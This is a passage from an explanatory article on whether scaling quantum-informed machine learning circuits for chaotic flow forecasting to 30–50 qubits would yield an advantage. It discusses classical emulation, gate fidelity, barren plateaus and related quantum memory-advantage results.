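### Would 50 qubits change the answer?

One could reply that the small circuits are only a demonstration, and that ordinary computers won't be able to simulate larger ones. Wang and colleagues estimate in the supplement that a 1,024 × 1,024 grid would need 30 to 50 qubits and 50 to 100 layers, with a controlled-Z fidelity above 99.9 percent. Wang also gave IQM an estimate of 30 to 50 qubits for weather forecasting.

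The estimate starts from 20 qubits because the grid has 2²⁰ points. This assumes that each bit string represents a grid point, which probably wasn't the case in the trained circuits. An emulator can run 20 qubits in 17 MB of memory, and the resulting map of a million probabilities would fit in an ordinary 8 MB file.

The remaining qubits would describe what the team calls feature channels. Ten of them could represent 1,024 velocity bins at each place. This would improve on one histogram for the whole flow because it could distinguish slow fluid near a wall from fast fluid in the middle. But each shot would still give only one velocity at one place, with no information about a second place at the same moment. A good workstation could also hold the state of all 30 qubits in memory.

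Fifty qubits would be too many for this kind of emulation, but a tensor network can still emulate a circuit with few layers if the qubits form a line. Each round of controlled-Z gates then at most doubles the width and height of the network's matrices. An eight-layer circuit has seven working rounds, so its matrices are never larger than 128 × 128. A 50-qubit version of the channel circuit would need at most 1.6 million complex numbers, or about 26 MB, which a laptop could handle.

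With 50 to 100 layers, this limit no longer helps, and exact simulation could become impractical. Such a circuit would also be hard to run on a quantum processor. Fifty qubits in a line need 49 controlled-Z gates per layer, or 2,450 in 50 layers. If each gate had a fidelity of exactly 99.9 percent, all of them would work in about 9 percent of shots with 50 layers and 0.7 percent with 100. At Garnet's 99.29 percent, all the gates in 50 layers would work in about 3 of every 100 million shots. A readout error of 3 percent per qubit would also put at least one wrong bit in 78 percent of the strings.

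Training is another difficulty. Suppose each of n qubits has a single y-rotation with a random angle, and the aim is to make the circuit always output a string of zeros. The probability of that string is the product of cos²(θ/2) over all the qubits, so the effect of changing one angle shrinks with every other qubit. The effect is typically about 0.004 for 10 qubits and 10⁻¹¹ for 50. The smallest change that 20,000 shots can register is one extra count, or 0.00005, so at 50 qubits the optimiser would have no usable signal, a problem known as a barren plateau.

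The MMD can reduce the problem if its kernel is wide enough to count samples close to the data as partial matches. But a wide kernel responds mostly to the coarse shape of the distribution, which a much smaller circuit could also learn. Using fewer layers or starting from angles close to a known solution may also help, although both can make the circuit easier to simulate classically.

With fifty qubits, the Q-Prior would also have to work differently. There would be about 10¹⁵ possible strings, too many to store a probability for each, so the forecaster would have to train on samples from the circuit, 20,000 of which take up 125 kB. But DySLIM already trains directly on samples from the simulation. To give an advantage, a large circuit would therefore have to produce better samples than the data it learned from, perhaps by filling gaps when the data are scarce. Wang and colleagues leave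 sparse and partial datasets to future work.

The evidence for a quantum memory advantage is better in a different setting. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a blog post about a 2026 paper by Haimeng Zhao and colleagues, describes a method that reads ordinary data one sample at a time. The method uses each sample to rotate a quantum state slightly, then discards the sample. The state gradually builds up a form of the data that quantum algorithms can use, and a special measurement procedure then extracts a compact classical model.

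Zhao and colleagues proved that a classical machine needs exponentially more memory to match this method on certain classification and dimensionality reduction tasks. With less memory than that, it needs super-polynomially more samples and time. On film reviews and genetic data from single cells, their method used 10,000 to 1,000,000 times less memory with fewer than 60 qubits.

This makes it plausible that a quantum computer of about the size Wang and colleagues have in mind could save memory on ordinary data. However, Quantum Frontiers describes logical qubits, which use error correction and each require many physical ones. The saving is in the memory needed while processing the data, and the proof covers specific tasks that don't include learning a flow's invariant measure. QIML keeps all its training data, stores a file of angles and has no comparable proof.

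The UCL team has since worked on the theory in *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026). IQM says this follow-up centres on a proven separation between quantum and classical methods. The newer theory involves measuring two copies of a quantum state together, which the original method never does, so such a proof wouldn't automatically extend to the circuits in the Science Advances paper.
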